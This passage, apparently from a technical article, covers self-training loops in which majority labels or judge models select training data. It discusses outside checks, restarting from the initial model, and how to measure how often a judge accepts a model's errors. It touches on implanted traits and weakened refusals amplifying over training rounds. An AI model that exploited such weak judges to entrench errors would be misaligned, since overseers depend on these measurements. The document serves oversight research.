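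To estimate the value of a check, the researchers compared the scores that GRPO gives a group of answers under the true label and under the majority label. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong number and two give the right one. GRPO rewards the five and penalizes the two under the majority label, and does the reverse under the true label. The distance between the two sets of scores is 5.3. If none of the eight answers is right, every answer scores zero under the true label, and the distance is 2.8. A check is therefore most valuable when some of the model's answers are right but the majority answer is wrong.

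Calculating this distance exactly requires the true answer, so the practical method uses small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the distribution of answers and the model's internal activity. The method keeps the most trustworthy majority labels, obtains true answers for the most valuable doubtful problems and drops the rest. Some of its advantage comes from dropping those problems. The version in the third row, which used perfect knowledge to choose which labels to check but kept the remaining wrong ones, did worse.

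The selection ratio gives a rough estimate of how many outside checks a loop needs. If a check always removes the error from an output that contains it, checking a fraction c of the accepted outputs with the error multiplies the selection ratio by 1 − c. To stop the growth, c must be at least 20% for a ratio of 1.25 and at least 75% for a ratio of 4. Random checks would have to cover the same fraction of all accepted outputs. If a detector made erroneous outputs ten times as likely as average to be checked, checking 2% of all accepted outputs would be enough for a ratio of 1.25.

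Outside evidence can help even if it is inexpensive and not very accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a training loop that rewarded a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean could verify it. In one comparison, this loop scored 35.40, while training with true answers scored 35.56. They also cite a tool whose approvals were correct 25% to 39% of the time. Giving extra votes to the answers it approved beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected hurt performance.

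These experiments ran many consecutive training steps, so they test repeated selection. But a detector that looks for answers that seem doubtful may miss an error that the model makes confidently every time. A developer can guard against this by reserving some checks for randomly chosen outputs.

### Restarting from the initial model

A loop can also restart from the initial model each round and train it on the latest data. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, this mostly stopped implanted traits from growing. Label refinement also restarts each round, but Ye and colleagues' comparison of it with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of restarting.

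Restarting each round from the reference model helps when training moves the model only part of the way toward its training data. Suppose a judge picks an erroneous answer whenever one appears among four, the error rate starts at 0.1%, and training moves the model 20% of the way toward the selected outputs. If each round continues from the last, the error rate grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round and reaches 9.7% after ten rounds. If each round restarts, the result is the same as mixing in 80% reference data, and the error rate stays below 0.4%.

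That protection disappears if training makes the model reproduce its data exactly. The new model then makes the error as often as it appears in the selected outputs, regardless of where training started.

Restarting also restores refusals that earlier rounds weakened, so the loss can't accumulate in the parameters from round to round. A single long round can still weaken refusals, as it did in Liu and colleagues' mathematics training. Restarting also means the model has to relearn what earlier rounds taught, which may require keeping the data from those rounds and training for longer.

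### What to measure

A judge's accuracy before training is weak evidence of its accuracy later. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring, at the start and end of training, how often the judge accepts the model's wrong answers and rejects its right ones.

For rare errors, an evaluator also needs a separate acceptance rate for each kind of error. An overall rate of 10% could mean that the judge accepts every kind one time in ten, or that it always accepts one kind and nearly always rejects the others. After each round, the evaluator can sample new outputs from the current model before the judge filters them and have an outside source identify the errors. The evaluator can then calculate the judge's acceptance rate and selection ratio for each kind. A selection ratio above 1 is a warning even if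 the error is still very rare.

The sample has to be large enough that it is likely to contain the error. If each output has the error with probability p, the chance that n independent outputs include at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-1,000 error, a 95% chance requires 2,995 outputs. If a detector can pick out a group in which one output in 20 has the error, checking 59 outputs from that group gives the same chance.

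Measuring growth in an error's rate takes many more outputs than finding the error once. If an error occurs in one of every 1,000 outputs, a sample of 3,000 would contain three on average, and six if the rate had doubled, but chance alone often produces such a difference. An evaluator would need about 23,500 outputs from each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

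Three examples are also too few to estimate how often the judge accepts an error. The evaluator could instead collect 200 examples of a suspected error from earlier rounds, or write them, and give them to the judge alongside 200 good outputs. That would be enough to easily distinguish an acceptance rate of 100% from one of 80%. Errors written for the test may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, so examples from the current model are better when enough exist.

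How an evaluator should spread samples depends on whether the error is rare within a prompt or across prompts. Finding an error that appears in few of the answers to one prompt may take 3,000 samples from that prompt. Finding a false answer that affects one prompt in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different prompts, and extra samples from the same prompts add almost nothing if the model answers them consistently.

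A model judge can do only part of this checking. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's biases can at most halve the number of true labels the evaluation needs.
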